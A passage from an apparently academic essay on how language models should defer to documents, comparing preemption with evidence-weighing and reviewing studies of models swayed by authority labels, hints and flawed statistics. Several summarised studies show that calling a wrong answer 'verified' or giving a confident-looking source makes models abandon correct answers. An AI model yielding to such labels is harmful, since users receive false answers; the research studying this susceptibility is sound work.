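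He doesn't say how often such claims turn out to be true, and the answer depends on the subject. Suppose experts in some field are right 99 times in 100, and a layperson finds 90 per cent of their false claims and 10 per cent of their true ones absurd. Out of 1,000 claims, 108 will seem absurd to her, and 99 of those will be true. If she rejected all 108, she would be wrong roughly 92 per cent of the time. But if only one true claim in 10,000 seemed absurd to her, almost all the claims she found absurd would be false.

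Modern physics is probably closer to the first case, and doses and torque values are much closer to the second. Doctors have often recommended surprising treatments, but presumably never 4,000 pills an hour. So Grundmann is right that a feeling of absurdity isn't enough by itself to justify rejecting what an expert says. But someone who knows how often that feeling has been wrong on a subject can still use it as evidence.

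### Experts who abuse their authority

An absurd claim is easy to notice, but Lackey's *Preemption and the Problem of the Predatory Expert* is about experts whose false claims sound plausible. One of her examples, as Hexsel retells it, is an American gynecologist who used his position to sexually assault thousands of patients over 30 years. Suppose such a doctor tells a worried patient that what he is doing is standard practice. This is a medical question on which he is an expert. Lackey argues that preemption would require the patient to believe him and set aside her reasons for thinking otherwise.

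In *False Authorities*, Jäger (2024) distinguishes predatory experts from quacks, who wrongly think they are competent, and from charlatans, who believe or know they aren't. A predatory expert is competent, so the patient wouldn't find him out by checking his qualifications.

Hexsel defends preemption against this objection. He first replies that preemption applies only when a layperson finds out what an expert believes, and this doctor doesn't believe what he is saying. Hexsel admits that this reply may be too easy, since the patient can't see into the doctor's mind. He adds that if the assault has already begun when the doctor speaks, the patient has good reason to doubt that he believes what he is saying.

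His better reply also covers a doctor who gives the assurance beforehand. An honest doctor would say that the procedure is standard, and so would one who was assaulting her, so the assurance is no evidence either way (it has a likelihood ratio of 1). She needs no medical knowledge to see this, only an ordinary understanding of how abusers behave, so preemption doesn't stop her from reasoning this way. Once she has, she can use all her other evidence.

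This reply doesn't undermine deference in general. An honest doctor who says that an ankle is sprained would have said something else if it were broken. The problem arises when the speaker would make the same claim whether or not it was true, usually because he has something to hide. A statement in a manual that the manual is genuine has the same defect, because a forger would include it too.

Hexsel shows that preemption lets the patient doubt the doctor, but she still has to think of doing so, and the habit of setting her own reasons aside could make this harder. Weighing can fail too, because if she gives his word its usual likelihood ratio of 36, it will outweigh even quite strong suspicions. On either view, she has to recognize that he would have said the same thing whether or not it was true.

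## Can a document be an authority for a language model?

A pump manual has no beliefs, so on some definitions it cannot be an authority. According to Lange, Alvin Goldman requires an authority to have beliefs and to be able to give reasons for its judgments. Functionalists such as Hauswald require only that an authority be in a better position to provide reliable knowledge.

Lange sides with the functionalists. It seems clear to him that some AI systems already serve as authorities, and he takes this as a reason to reject definitions that require beliefs. The same argument works for timetables and dictionaries. Dorst and colleagues even count objective chances as experts, though chances have no beliefs either. For example, someone who knows that a coin has a 50 per cent chance of landing heads should have a credence of 0.5 in heads.

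### The author, the publisher or the page

Even if a manual can be an authority, it is unclear whether the model should defer to the engineer who worked out the torque, the company that published the manual, or the text itself.

There may be no such engineer, because a committee may have compiled the table with software without anyone forming a belief about this particular bolt. Even if someone does hold a belief, the manual may not express it. A company worried about lawsuits, for example, might print a shorter service interval than its engineers think necessary. The review of Zagzebski's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews distinguishes believing something because another person believes it from believing it because that person says so, which also requires trusting that the person is sincere.

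A document's publisher is a better candidate for an authority than the document itself. The publisher has a track record, can issue corrections, and bears some responsibility for what readers come to believe. McMyler thought satellite navigation lacked this responsibility. Jäger's definition, which Lange quotes, also requires an authority to be "able, and prepared" to help someone reach their epistemic goals, and of the two, only the publisher can be prepared to help. Zagzebski allows communities to be authorities, even ones distant in time and space, so a publishing company should qualify too.

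But the model only gets the text. Suppose the engineers are right 98 per cent of the time, the printer and the scanner each reproduce a figure correctly 99 per cent of the time, and the application fetches the page for the right pump 97 per cent of the time. If any error makes the figure wrong, the figure in the input is right 0.98 × 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.97, or about 93 per cent of the time. The error rate has risen from the engineers' 2 per cent to about 7 per cent, and the largest increase comes from fetching the page, which neither the engineers nor their employer controls. So the publisher is the reason to trust the text, but how far to trust it depends on how reliable it is when it reaches the model.

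### More reliable than this reader

Lange says in a footnote that an authority only has to be better placed than the person who defers to it, while an expert has to know more than most people. So the same manual can be an authority for one model but not for another.

If a model learned the bolt's torque only from this manual, its memory can't be more accurate than the page. It could be more accurate if its training also included a later service bulletin, or a few hundred complaints from mechanics whose bolts had snapped. The page will usually be better than the model's memory on exact figures that appear in few other places and on anything that changed after training ended. It is more likely to be worse on points that many later texts have corrected.

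To apply this, a model needs an accurate estimate of its own reliability on the question at hand. Like the reader who kept her own answers only where she felt certain, it can improve on always deferring to the manual only if it can identify the questions on which it is more reliable.

It is doubtful whether models can do this. According to *Certainty robustness* (2026), an earlier paper, "Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know", found that large enough models can predict to some extent whether their answers are correct. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) reports similar findings from later work but adds that this ability weakens on questions that need a lot of reasoning or differ from the training data. Another option is to train models to predict their accuracy before they answer, as *Position* (2026) proposes. It also notes that models are often overconfident and that reinforcement learning,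 a common later stage of training, can make this worse.

The results in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) are less encouraging. They show no clear difference between models' confidence in their correct and incorrect answers. On some questions, a model had almost no confidence in a wrong answer when a user had proposed it, but up to 60 per cent confidence when the answer was its own.

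If a model's confidence were too high by a constant amount, one could correct for it. But when confidence is unrelated to accuracy, no correction can show which questions the model can answer better than the manual. Such a model should treat the manual as the authority on every question, provided the manual is more reliable overall.

A better signal is whether a model's answers agree when it is asked the same question in several phrasings, though checking this takes more computation. *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* (2026) compared three ways of estimating a model's confidence in facts about the world, and this one was the best calibrated.

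### Better informed or better at judging

The philosopher Ned Hall distinguished two kinds of expert. A database-expert has more information than we do, while an analyst-expert is, in Hall's words, "particularly good at evaluating the relevance of one proposition to another". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Chance versus Randomness* applies the distinction to objective chance, but it also fits people. A club secretary who has every result since 1950 is a database-expert on the club. A statistician who has seen none of those results but could say what they show about the new manager is an analyst-expert.

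Complete deference suits a database-expert. An analyst-expert calls for Elga's guru rule, which applies the expert's judgment to one's own evidence.

A document can easily be a database-expert, but it can be an analyst-expert only for evidence that its writers foresaw. A manual might give 45 newton metres for a joint with a soft gasket and 60 for one with a metal gasket, and a dosing table might have a row for each range of body weight. These entries are expert judgments about what a piece of evidence means. But if the technician reports corroded threads and the manual doesn't mention corrosion, the model has no expert judgment to adopt and has to work out for itself what the corrosion means for the torque.

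So a model could defer to the manual for the figure and use its own reasoning to decide how the figure applies to the pump on the bench. This is narrower than the deference a patient can give a doctor, who usually knows the relevant facts and can also judge how they apply to the patient.

Gallow's *Local and Global Deference* helps to explain which further evidence should disturb deference. Following David Lewis, Gallow calls evidence admissible if one should go on deferring after learning it, and he proposes that anything that might be the expert's total evidence is admissible. On this principle, if a model's training happened to include everything the manual's writers knew about the pump, that alone would be no reason to stop deferring to them. But the principle doesn't cover a measurement the technician took this morning.

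### Documents that report and documents that settle

The leaflet in a box of pills lists dizziness as a side effect, but the pills would make some people dizzy even if the leaflet didn't mention it. A shop's 14-day returns policy, by contrast, sets the limit, which would have been 21 days if the shop had written that instead.

The leaflet reports a fact, whereas the policy creates one, just as a statute creates legal requirements. This difference matches Keren's point that practical authorities, unlike experts, can create new reasons.

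Suppose a model remembers from its training that the shop allows 30 days, but the shop's genuine current policy gives 14. The memory is no evidence against the policy, because the policy sets the limit and there is no further fact for the memory to be right about. The model is remembering an old policy, or perhaps another shop's. The genuine current policy gives 14 if the limit is 14 and never otherwise, so its likelihood ratio is infinite and it outweighs any prior odds short of certainty. A model that weighs the policy against its memory will reach the same answer as one that lets the policy preempt its memory. Content-independence, which caused trouble in the case of the 4,500 newton metres, is harmless here because whatever number the policy gave would have been the limit.

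The model may still be unsure whether it has the genuine current policy. Suppose its credence that it does is 0.97 after reading the page, and there is a 0.2 chance that the limit is 14 days even if it doesn't. Its credence in a 14-day limit should then be 0.97 + 0.03 × 0.2, or about 0.98. The 0.2 comes from its stored knowledge, which may also affect the 0.97. For example, if the model remembers that the shop announced a change to 30 days on a particular date, it has good reason to suspect that the page is out of date. It may also need to know a fair amount of law to interpret an ambiguous policy.

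Whether a document settles something depends on the question. The pump manual settles what torque the maker specifies, which could matter for a warranty claim, but it only reports what torque will hold the joint. An agency's web page summarizing a statute usually only reports the law, which the statute itself settles.

### A test for replacing and weighing

For documents that report, the two policies still disagree, and one can write the difference as a single number. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication of odds into addition. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) models learning from examples in the input this way, with final log-odds equal to the prior log-odds plus the log of the likelihood ratio. To allow for preemption, one needs a coefficient on the prior:

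final log-odds = b × prior log-odds + w

Here w is the document's weight, the logarithm of its likelihood ratio, and b measures how much the model's earlier opinion still counts. If the document replaces that opinion, b is 0. If the model adds the document to it as independent evidence, b is 1. With the manual's likelihood ratio of 19, the model's credence in 45 comes out as follows:

| Credence in 45 before reading | After, if b = 0 | After, if b = 0.5 | After, if b = 1 |
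|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 0.2 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.28 |

In the first two rows, the model answers "45" whatever b is. Its final credence on a single question isn't enough to determine b either, since 0.83 could come from a model that weighs a manual it thinks is 95 per cent reliable against its own answer, or from one that defers completely to a manual it thinks is 83 per cent reliable. To find b, a tester has to compare firm stored answers with shaky ones and measure how much the final log-odds change with the prior log-odds.

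Doing this takes more than finding out how strong the prior has to be before the model sticks to its own answer. The switch comes where b × prior log-odds + w equals zero, so it reveals only the ratio of w to b. A model with a b of 1 and a likelihood ratio of 19 gives the same answer to every question as a model with a b of 0.5 and a likelihood ratio of about 4.4, and the two differ only in how confident they are.

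In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) demonstrate a related problem with coin tosses. Someone who starts with no idea how a coin is weighted and sees one head in two tosses should have a credence of 0.5 that the next toss will be heads, and so should someone who sees twenty in forty. One more head should move the first person to 0.6 and the second only to about 0.51. The researchers gave nine models opinions about a coin in several ways, including by reporting a source's figure and how often that source had been accurate, and then showed them new tosses. With the source's figure, one question about the coin got a reported figure that no new tosses shifted, which looks like preemption. On a different question that should have had the same answer, the source's figure had the same weight as 54 tosses, which looks like weighing. A tester who changes the question may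 therefore be measuring a different b.

### Low values of b without preemption

Even a model that weighs evidence perfectly will have a low b if it learned from the same text as the document's writers. Suppose its odds of 4 to 1 in favor of 60 come from a set of general bolt tables and a mechanic's report, each counting 2 to 1. The manual's writers had already taken the tables into account but never saw the report. Only the report should affect the answer, because using the tables again would count them twice. The odds on 45 are then 19 to 2, a credence of about 0.90, and b is 0.5. If the writers had seen the report too, b would be 0.

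A b of 0 is therefore evidence of preemption only if the model's stored knowledge had something to add. A b above 0 doesn't rule out Grundmann's version, since he also lets a reader count evidence she has reason to think the expert lacks.

Models may also neglect prior odds when there is no authority to defer to. *Represented but misread* (2026) gave base models, which haven't yet been trained as assistants, a set of texts to classify and the frequency of each answer in that set. Their log-odds shifted in the right direction, but by only 6 to 51 per cent of the ideal amount. The frequencies had a larger effect on most of the assistant models.

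Errors in measuring the prior have a similar effect. If a quarter of the variation in the measured prior log-odds comes from how the tester phrased the questions, a true b of 1 will look like 0.75. Averaging over several phrasings would reduce this error.

Comparing two sources avoids some of these difficulties. The tester attributes the same figure first to the manual and then to an anonymous forum post, and asks the same questions both times. If the model weighs both as independent evidence, w should be higher for the manual and b should stay the same. If the model lets the manual preempt its own reasons, b should also be lower for the manual. The model's stored knowledge on these questions should come from neither source, which is hard to ensure without access to the training data.

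Measuring only how far a model moves is not enough to tell whether it added a document to its own reasons or replaced them. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) gave models evidence one piece at a time and subtracted their starting log-odds from their later ones. After 16 pieces, Claude Opus 5 had moved least. Its odds on the truth had grown by a factor of about 1.4, compared with 2.7 for the model that moved farthest. The paper presents this measure as independent of the starting belief, which is true if b, the weight a model gives its starting log-odds, is 1. A preempting model that goes from 0.2 to 0.95 after reading the manual has multiplied its odds by 76, but the manual's likelihood ratio is only 19. The other factor of 4 comes from discarding its own opinion.

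### Context-aware decoding

Engineers have been adjusting the balance between documents and stored knowledge for several years. The best-known method is context-aware decoding, from Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*. It runs the model twice, with and without the document, and combines the logits, which are the raw scores that a model gives to each possible next word:

score = (1 + α) × logit with the document − α × logit without it

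The difference between two words' logits is the log-odds of one against the other, so the formula applies directly to the bolt, if one pretends that "45" and "60" are single words. Call the prior log-odds L. If the model weighs the manual as independent evidence, its log-odds with the manual are L + w. The formula then gives:

(1 + α) × (L + w) − α × L = L + (1 + α) × w

The method keeps the whole prior and multiplies the document's weight by 1 + α, so the model still weighs the document against its prior instead of letting the document preempt it. When α is 1, the manual's likelihood ratio goes from 19 to 19², or 361, and a model that began with a credence of 0.2 in "45" ends at about 0.99. That is too confident, since the manual is right only 95 per cent of the time. A model that began with a credence of 0.998 in "60" would still answer "60", whereas a preempting model would answer "45".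 If the document has no bearing on the question, w is 0 and the method changes nothing, as Shi and colleagues point out in a footnote.

The method is described as downweighting prior knowledge, but when b is 1 it does so only relative to the document. For other values of b, the coefficient on the prior is b − α × (1 − b). With α at 1 and b at 0.5, the coefficient is 0, so the method happens to produce exact preemption. With α still at 1 and b at 0.25, it is −0.5, so the more firmly the model believed in 60, the more confident it becomes in 45, which neither view of authority recommends.

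The method worked as its designers intended. In one test, they replaced the right answer in a document with a random wrong one and counted how often the model gave the replacement. For the 30-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA, the method raised that rate from 9.6 to 37.7 per cent. This is the right test if the model is supposed to follow the document over its own answer, but the method gives the document just as much extra weight when the document is wrong.

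Later methods vary the adjustment. *CoCoA* (2025) argues that a fixed α corrects too much when the document and the model already agree, so it sets the balance between them using several measures of conflict and confidence. *Mitigating Context-Memory Conflicts in LLMs through Dynamic Cognitive Reconciliation Decoding* (2026) first predicts whether the document and the model conflict. If not, the model answers as usual; otherwise, α changes from word to word.

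Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026) showed in *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware* that several of these methods share one formula and nearly always strengthen the document's influence. Their own method can also weaken it. At each word, it compares the highest probability the model gives any candidate with the document and without it. If b is again 1, the method multiplies the document's weight by a number between 1 and 2 when that probability is higher with the document, and by a number between 0 and 1 otherwise.

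Jiang and colleagues tested the new method on four fairly small models. When a model could answer a question correctly by itself but the document gave a wrong answer, the older methods kept the right answer less than 3.5 per cent of the time, and the new one between 16 and 33 per cent. When the document was right and the model wrong, three of the four models did 2 to 4 percentage points worse with the new method than with ordinary decoding, and the fourth did much better, although Jiang and colleagues say the method does not reduce accuracy on these questions.

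Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the method judges a document's credibility from a single number, the difference in confidence, without modeling the reliability of the source. A safety agency and an anonymous blogger would get the same weight if their sentences produced the same probabilities.

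## Do language models replace their own answer or weigh it against the source?

Language models already balance their stored answers against the source, and decoding methods adjust that balance. Most experimenters have counted how often a model changes its answer, and few have set out to measure how much the stored answer still affects the final one.

*ClashEval* (Kevin Wu, Eric Wu and James Zou, 2024) is an early study of when retrieved information overrides a model's prior answer. Models from that time are now out of date, but Li and colleagues built on the framework for their 2026 study of user and document assertions.

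### Does the model's own answer still count?

Li and colleagues tested 27 models from the GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Qwen3 families on multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge and school mathematics. They asked each question alone, then added right or wrong assertions from a user, a document or both. They used a regression to estimate how much each source changed the odds of a correct answer.

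On the mathematics questions, GPT-4o's odds of answering correctly were about 11 times as high if it had got the question right by itself, but only 2.6 times as high if the document was correct. For Llama 3 8B, a much smaller model, the odds were 8 times as high if it had got the question right by itself and 50 times as high if the document was correct.

Li and colleagues turn these numbers into shares of influence. GPT-4o's own knowledge gets 75 per cent on mathematics and 79 per cent on everyday questions, while Llama 3 8B's gets 7 per cent on mathematics. The Llama family averages 38 per cent. (They give 77 per cent for the GPT-4o family, but that is the average for GPT-4o alone. Including GPT-4o-mini brings it down to about 65.)

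Llama 3 8B's own knowledge multiplied its odds by 8, not far below GPT-4o's 11, so its share of 7 per cent doesn't mean that it nearly ignores what it knows. The two models seem to differ much more in the weight they give the source (w in the log-odds formula) than in the weight they give their own earlier opinion (b).

These odds ratios compare questions a model gets right with questions it gets wrong, whereas estimating b requires comparing its high-confidence answers with its low-confidence ones. The regression also pools prompts containing a document with prompts containing only a user's assertion, so a model that let documents, but not users' assertions, preempt its answer would still appear to rely on its own knowledge.

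When a model was right and a source was wrong, the model kept its answer only 31 to 41 per cent of the time on average, depending on the dataset and the source. When the model was wrong and the source was right, it accepted the correction 78 to 90 per cent of the time. Li and colleagues call a model "impressionable" if it usually accepts corrections but keeps fewer than half of its right answers, and 18 to 26 of the 27 models met that description.

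These models gave up wrong answers more readily than right ones, which suggests that their stored knowledge still had some effect. A model that let the source replace its own answer would have followed the source equally often in both cases. Models presumably hold their right answers more firmly. When a model's first choice is wrong, its second choice is often correct, which may also help explain the difference.

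Prompting and training can easily shift the balance between a model's own answer and the source. When Li and colleagues told Qwen3-8B to answer only from its own knowledge, it kept 57 per cent of its right answers against a wrong source, up from 45 per cent. They also trained the same model, in its mode without written reasoning, on a mixture of right, wrong and conflicting assertions. It then kept 67 per cent of its right answers, up from 18 per cent, but accepted only 65 per cent of corrections, down from 92 per cent. The training made the model better at telling good assertions from bad ones, but also less likely to change its answer in general.

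Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, came much closer to measuring b. They added a hint to four-option exam questions, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (C). What do you think?" Other versions replaced the professor with "my friend" or "my dog". They ran each prompt 200 or 500 times on three small models that reason before answering (Qwen 3.5 2B, Gemma 4 E2B and SmolLM3 3B) and counted how often each model chose the suggested option.

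They then looked at options that a model chose between 10 and 90 per cent of the time without a hint, and estimated how the log-odds with the hint depended on the log-odds without it. The slope, b, would be 0 if the model replaced its own answer with the source's, and 1 if it weighed the two as independent evidence. The estimate was between 0.91 and 1.10 for every model and every source.

If the professor's opinion had replaced the models' own reasons, b should have been lower for the professor than for the dog. It was 1.06 for the professor and 1.08 for the dog in Qwen, 0.92 for both in Gemma, and 0.98 and 0.99 in SmolLM3. Qwen and Gemma did give the professor's opinion more weight. On average, it multiplied Qwen's odds on the suggested option by about 47, while the dog's multiplied them by 11. In Gemma, the figures were about 31 and 8.

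One would expect this pattern from weighing, but it is an average, and individual questions varied a lot around it. The odds also come from how often a model gave an answer over hundreds of runs, which may not match its confidence in any single run. A defender of preemption could also say that an unnamed professor never counted as an authority for the models, so nothing in the experiment should have triggered preemption.

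### The effect of calling a source "verified"

Kumar and Chopra attributed wrong answers to a "verified source" and tested models closer to the ones people work with. Five of the eight were open-weight models, which anyone can download and inspect, and the other three were GPT-5.4, Grok 4.20 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models answered trivia questions in their own words. They abandoned their answers at high rates, except for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which showed no increase in wrong answers.

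Kumar and Chopra also varied the wording of the suggestion while keeping the wrong answer the same. In all five open-weight models, a hedged suggestion changed the fewest answers and a "verified source" changed the most, although two intermediate wordings didn't always follow the order of how authoritative they sounded. So the models were responding to the suggestion's apparent authority, not just to seeing an answer in the prompt.

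Both policies can explain that. A weighing model would give a more authoritative note a larger w, and a preempting model would more often accept the note as coming from an authority. The rate at which a model abandons its answers therefore can't show which policy it follows. Suppose a model abandons 70 per cent of its correct answers. If it is weighing, the 30 per cent it keeps should be the ones it was surest of. If it preempts whenever it accepts the note, it might have been no surer of the answers it keeps than of the rest.

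Neither policy gives a good reason to follow such a note. The note doesn't identify its source or who verified it, and a forger would also label it "verified".

Kumar and Chopra then looked inside the models. As a model reads a prompt, each layer of the network produces long lists of numbers called activations. They averaged the activations for prompts with a wrong answer from a source, and subtracted the average for the same questions without one. The result is a direction, a pattern of differences that goes with the presence of the source's note. They found another direction for a user who claims to be "a domain expert" and gives the same wrong answer. They could then remove either direction while the model was answering. The table gives the change, in percentage points, in how often a model went along with the wrong answer:

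| Model | Direction removed | Wrong answer from a source | Wrong answer from a user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | source | −70 | −17 |
| Qwen3.5 | user | −11 | −42 |
| GPT-OSS | source | −78 | +8 |
| GPT-OSS | user | −9 | −16 |
| OLMo-3.1 | source | −64 | −37 |
| OLMo-3.1 | user | 0 | −34 |

In Qwen3.5 and GPT-OSS, removing the user or source direction mostly affected the matching kind of deference. The results were less clear-cut in OLMo-3.1, where removing the user direction had no effect on deference to sources, but removing the source direction reduced agreement with users slightly more than removing the user direction did. Kumar and Chopra left a fourth model, OLMo-2, out of their conclusion because removing a direction for its general assistant persona reduced deference to sources about as much as removing the source direction did.

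A further experiment on the same three models left the prompt unchanged and shifted the models' activations along the difference between a source speaking and a user speaking. Shifting a source's statement towards the "user" side removed between 55 and 61 per cent of the gap between the two kinds of deference. Shifting a user's statement towards the "source" side made the models more likely to follow it.

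So deference to sources and agreement with users are partly separable, even though the two directions are almost parallel. A developer who trains a model not to flatter its users can't assume it will also resist a bad document. The experiments don't show whether either kind of deference replaces the model's own answer or is weighed against it, because a direction that controls how much weight a source gets would produce the same results. Kumar and Chopra also didn't test whether a model with the source direction removed can still learn from a correct source.

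### Which sources do models believe?

A label like "verified" is useful to a model only if information with that label is more likely to be correct. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) studied which labels influence models. They gave 13 open-weight models two tables about an invented person, building or event. The tables differed in one detail, such as a date of birth. The researchers recorded how likely each model was to choose each version, then attributed the tables to invented sources and measured how that likelihood changed.

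Eleven of the 13 models preferred both government agencies and newspapers to private individuals and social media users, and government agencies ranked first overall. Newspapers with a larger circulation and accounts with more followers also carried more weight. All the models preferred information with a source to information without one, even if the source was a random username.

This ranking is sensible, since a government registry is probably a better source for a date of birth than a stranger on the internet. But because everything in the experiment was invented, the models had no stored answer to replace or weigh against the source. The experiment therefore shows that the type of source affects w, and it provides no evidence about b.

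Schuster and colleagues could also reverse these preferences by repeating the information from the less credible source. If the repetitions have no independent basis, a model swayed by them is counting the same evidence more than once, as with the copied websites. It could avoid this mistake either by deferring completely to the more credible source or by weighing the evidence properly.

A model's stated preference between sources doesn't always match the source it follows. Schuster and colleagues also asked models which of two sources was more credible, and in 38 of 195 comparisons the answer was the opposite of the preference the model had shown when choosing between tables. Testing a model on conflicting documents is therefore a better way for an operator to find out which ones it will follow than asking it.

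*AuthorityBench* (Yao, Zhang and Bi, 2026) directly tested how well five models, the largest with 32 billion parameters, could rate the authority of web domains. It compared their ratings with Google's PageRank score, which depends on how many other important pages link to a page. The best correlation was about 0.75, where 1 would be a perfect match. Showing the models some text from each site usually made their judgments worse. When Qwen3-8B ranked ten domains, for example, adding the text lowered the correlation from 0.54 to 0.20.

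Models seem to contain some information about which sites have a high standing, and reading the sites can interfere with their use of it. But PageRank measures how prominent a site is, and a prominent site can still be wrong about the question at hand. Yao and colleagues partly address this with 120 yes-or-no questions on subjects such as medicine, where picking documents by their authority made the models' answers more accurate. This result doesn't favor either view of deference, because a model has to pick good sources whether it lets them replace its own reasons or adds them to those reasons.

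A record of past answers is better evidence of reliability than a name or a link. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (Guan, 2026) showed six models the full log of two invented villagers' forecasts of a river's level over twenty weeks. One villager was right 18 times and the other 10 times. The models then rated how likely a new forecast from each villager was to be true.

With no other information, a forecaster who is right 90 per cent of the time should get a credence of about 0.9 and one who is right half the time should get 0.5, a gap of 40 points. Twenty forecasts is a short record, so it is reasonable to allow for luck, and a standard way is to add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each record. That gives 19/22 and 11/22, a gap of about 36 points. The models' gaps ranged from 15.5 points in Llama 3.3 70B to 41.1 in Qwen3.5-27B. All six models used the record, but four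 had gaps of 30 points or less, so they gave it too little weight.

Guan also asked about other village events, such as whether a recurring fever came from conditions in the goat pens or from spirits of the burial ground. Five models rated natural explanations 18 to 30 points higher when they came from the better forecaster, but rated spiritual ones hardly any higher. The models may have been limiting an expert's authority to her domain, but they had also rated the spiritual claims close to zero to begin with, which left little room for a difference. When they answered as residents of a village where people believe in spirits, the forecaster's record still raised natural explanations more than spiritual ones in four of the five models, but not in Qwen.

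The domain the models drew for the forecaster's authority was still wider than Grundmann's account allows. Skill at predicting a river does little to qualify someone to diagnose fevers, so a reader who followed Grundmann would not let the forecaster's word replace her own view of the goat pens. A reader who weighs his word against her own reasons could count his record as weak evidence that he is generally observant, but 30 points seems like a lot for that.

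### Impossible statistics

Models don't always use evidence against a source, even when they can recognize it. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) gave six models a workplace message thread in which four sources disagreed about a number. In one thread, the consensus was that a company kept about 82 per cent of its customers, but an analyst said 49 per cent and explained how he had calculated it. He reported a 95 per cent confidence interval (the range that should probably contain the true figure) of 48.97 to 49.03.

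That interval is impossible for a study of this size. With 2,400 customers and a rate of 49 per cent, the interval should be about 4 percentage points wide, but the analyst's is 0.06 wide. When Pradhan and Goley showed the models such a claim by itself and asked for a statistical review, each of the six identified the flaw at least 95 per cent of the time.

Pradhan and Goley measured a lone dissenting source's influence on a model's estimate, using a scale where 0 means that the estimate matches the average of the other sources and 1 means that it matches the dissenter. A description of a plausible method moved the models most of the way towards the dissenter. Adding valid statistics moved them further, and adding impossible statistics had about 74 per cent as much extra effect.

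Five of the six models exposed their reasoning. On the retention question, this reasoning contained doubts about the statistic in between 12 and 29 per cent of cases, but about half to three quarters of those responses still endorsed the analyst. Claude Sonnet 4.5 described the interval as suspicious but still estimated 52 to 55 per cent, which is between 0.82 and 0.91 on the scale of influence.

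The models seem to respond to how careful the analyst's work looks. They aren't deferring to rank, because he is not the senior person in the thread. Neither view of authority permits what they did with the numbers, since an impossible interval shouldn't make him more persuasive on either view. A model that weighs his claim against its own reasons should treat the interval as a defeater and count it against him. A model that lets his claim replace its own reasons could stop treating him as an authority, because the interval is a clear mistake in Raz's sense, one a reader can spot without redoing the study.

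Telling the models to think critically had almost no effect. Pradhan and Goley also tried a checklist that named the exact errors to look for, which they admit is unrealistic. They concluded that it only produced blanket skepticism, but by their own figures, two models became somewhat more selective. With the checklist, the influence of impossible statistics on Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 0.67 to 0.28, while the influence of valid ones fell from 0.68 to 0.50, so Opus also became too suspicious of good evidence. In GPT-5.4, the influence of impossible statistics fell by 0.22 and that of valid ones by only 0.04. In Qwen 32B, the checklist increased the influence of both.

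### When the source's reliability is stated

In most of these experiments, the models had to judge for themselves how good a source was. In *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, Chu and Huang (2026) gave the models the rules instead. They wrote 324 scenarios in which a model works with an imperfect partner and makes three decisions in a row, such as whether to delegate a task, check the work or take over. The prompt states how the partner performs and what each action costs, so Chu and Huang could calculate the best choice at every step.

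GPT-5.6 Sol made the best choice 99 per cent of the time and got all three decisions right in 314 scenarios. The other six models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, chose correctly between 81 and 93 per cent of the time.

Models often made the mistake of buying tests that cost more than they were expected to save. In one scenario, testing a junior source cost 0.30 units and would reduce later losses by only 0.046 on average, but six of the seven models bought the test. In 32 similar scenarios where no test was worthwhile, Sonnet 5 bought one 29 times. Many of these tests could not have improved any later decision.

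So at least one recent model can work out how far to rely on a partner if it knows the rules. However, the partners were not documents, and the models had no stored knowledge about them. Because the models had no prior opinion to use, one that weighs all its evidence and one that lets a partner's word replace its own opinion could both score 99 per cent.

Guo and colleagues gave Qwen 3.5 2B and Gemma 4 E2B multiple-choice questions on which the models had their own opinions. They told the models that a predictor was correct a certain percentage of the time and otherwise picked one of the three wrong options at random, then told them which option it had picked.

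The right response follows from the likelihood ratio. Let r be the predictor's reliability, and suppose it picks option C. If C is correct, the probability of this is r. If C is wrong, the predictor picks C only when it makes a mistake and happens to land on C out of three wrong options, so the probability is (1 − r)/3. The likelihood ratio in favor of C is therefore:

r ÷ ((1 − r)/3) = 3r/(1 − r)

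At a reliability of 25 per cent, the ratio is 0.75/0.75, or 1. The predictor is no better than a random guess, so the model's credences should stay where they were. At 0 per cent, the ratio is 0. Because the predictor is never right, its choice of C rules C out, and the model should share C's probability among the other options in proportion to their own. If it began with 0.1 for A, 0.2 for B, 0.4 for C and 0.3 for D, it should end with about 0.17, 0.33, 0 and 0.5.

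Guo and colleagues report the average shift in log-odds at each reliability. Converted into likelihood ratios, the models treated the predictor's choice as follows:

| Stated reliability | Correct ratio | Gemma 4 E2B | Qwen 3.5 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 5.6 | 7.4 |
| 5% | 0.16 | 4.5 | 12.5 |
| 25% | 1 | 4.9 | 14.8 |
| 50% | 3 | 5.0 | 18 |
| 75% | 9 | 5.4 | 27 |
| 95% | 57 | 6.8 | 54 |
| 100% | no limit | 8.2 | 82 |

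Without a prediction, Gemma and Qwen both chose the option in question about 49 per cent of the time. When a predictor no better than chance picked that option, Gemma chose it 72 per cent of the time and Qwen 85 per cent. When the predictor was never right, Gemma chose it 73 per cent of the time and Qwen 79 per cent.

Neither view of authority permits a model to move towards the choice of a predictor that is at chance or never right. On the total-evidence view, a predictor at chance has no weight, and one that is never right is strong evidence against whatever it chooses. On the preemption view, neither predictor is an authority, so neither should replace the model's own reasons.

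Qwen gave almost exactly the right weight to a predictor that was right 95 per cent of the time. Its ratio was 54, and the correct ratio was 57. Gemma gave the same predictor far too little weight, with a ratio of only 6.8, and its answers barely changed with the percentage.

The dog's opinion multiplied Qwen's odds by 11. The same formula, 3r/(1 − r), equals 11 when r is 11/14, so Qwen weighted the dog's opinion as if the dog got 79 per cent of four-option exam questions right.

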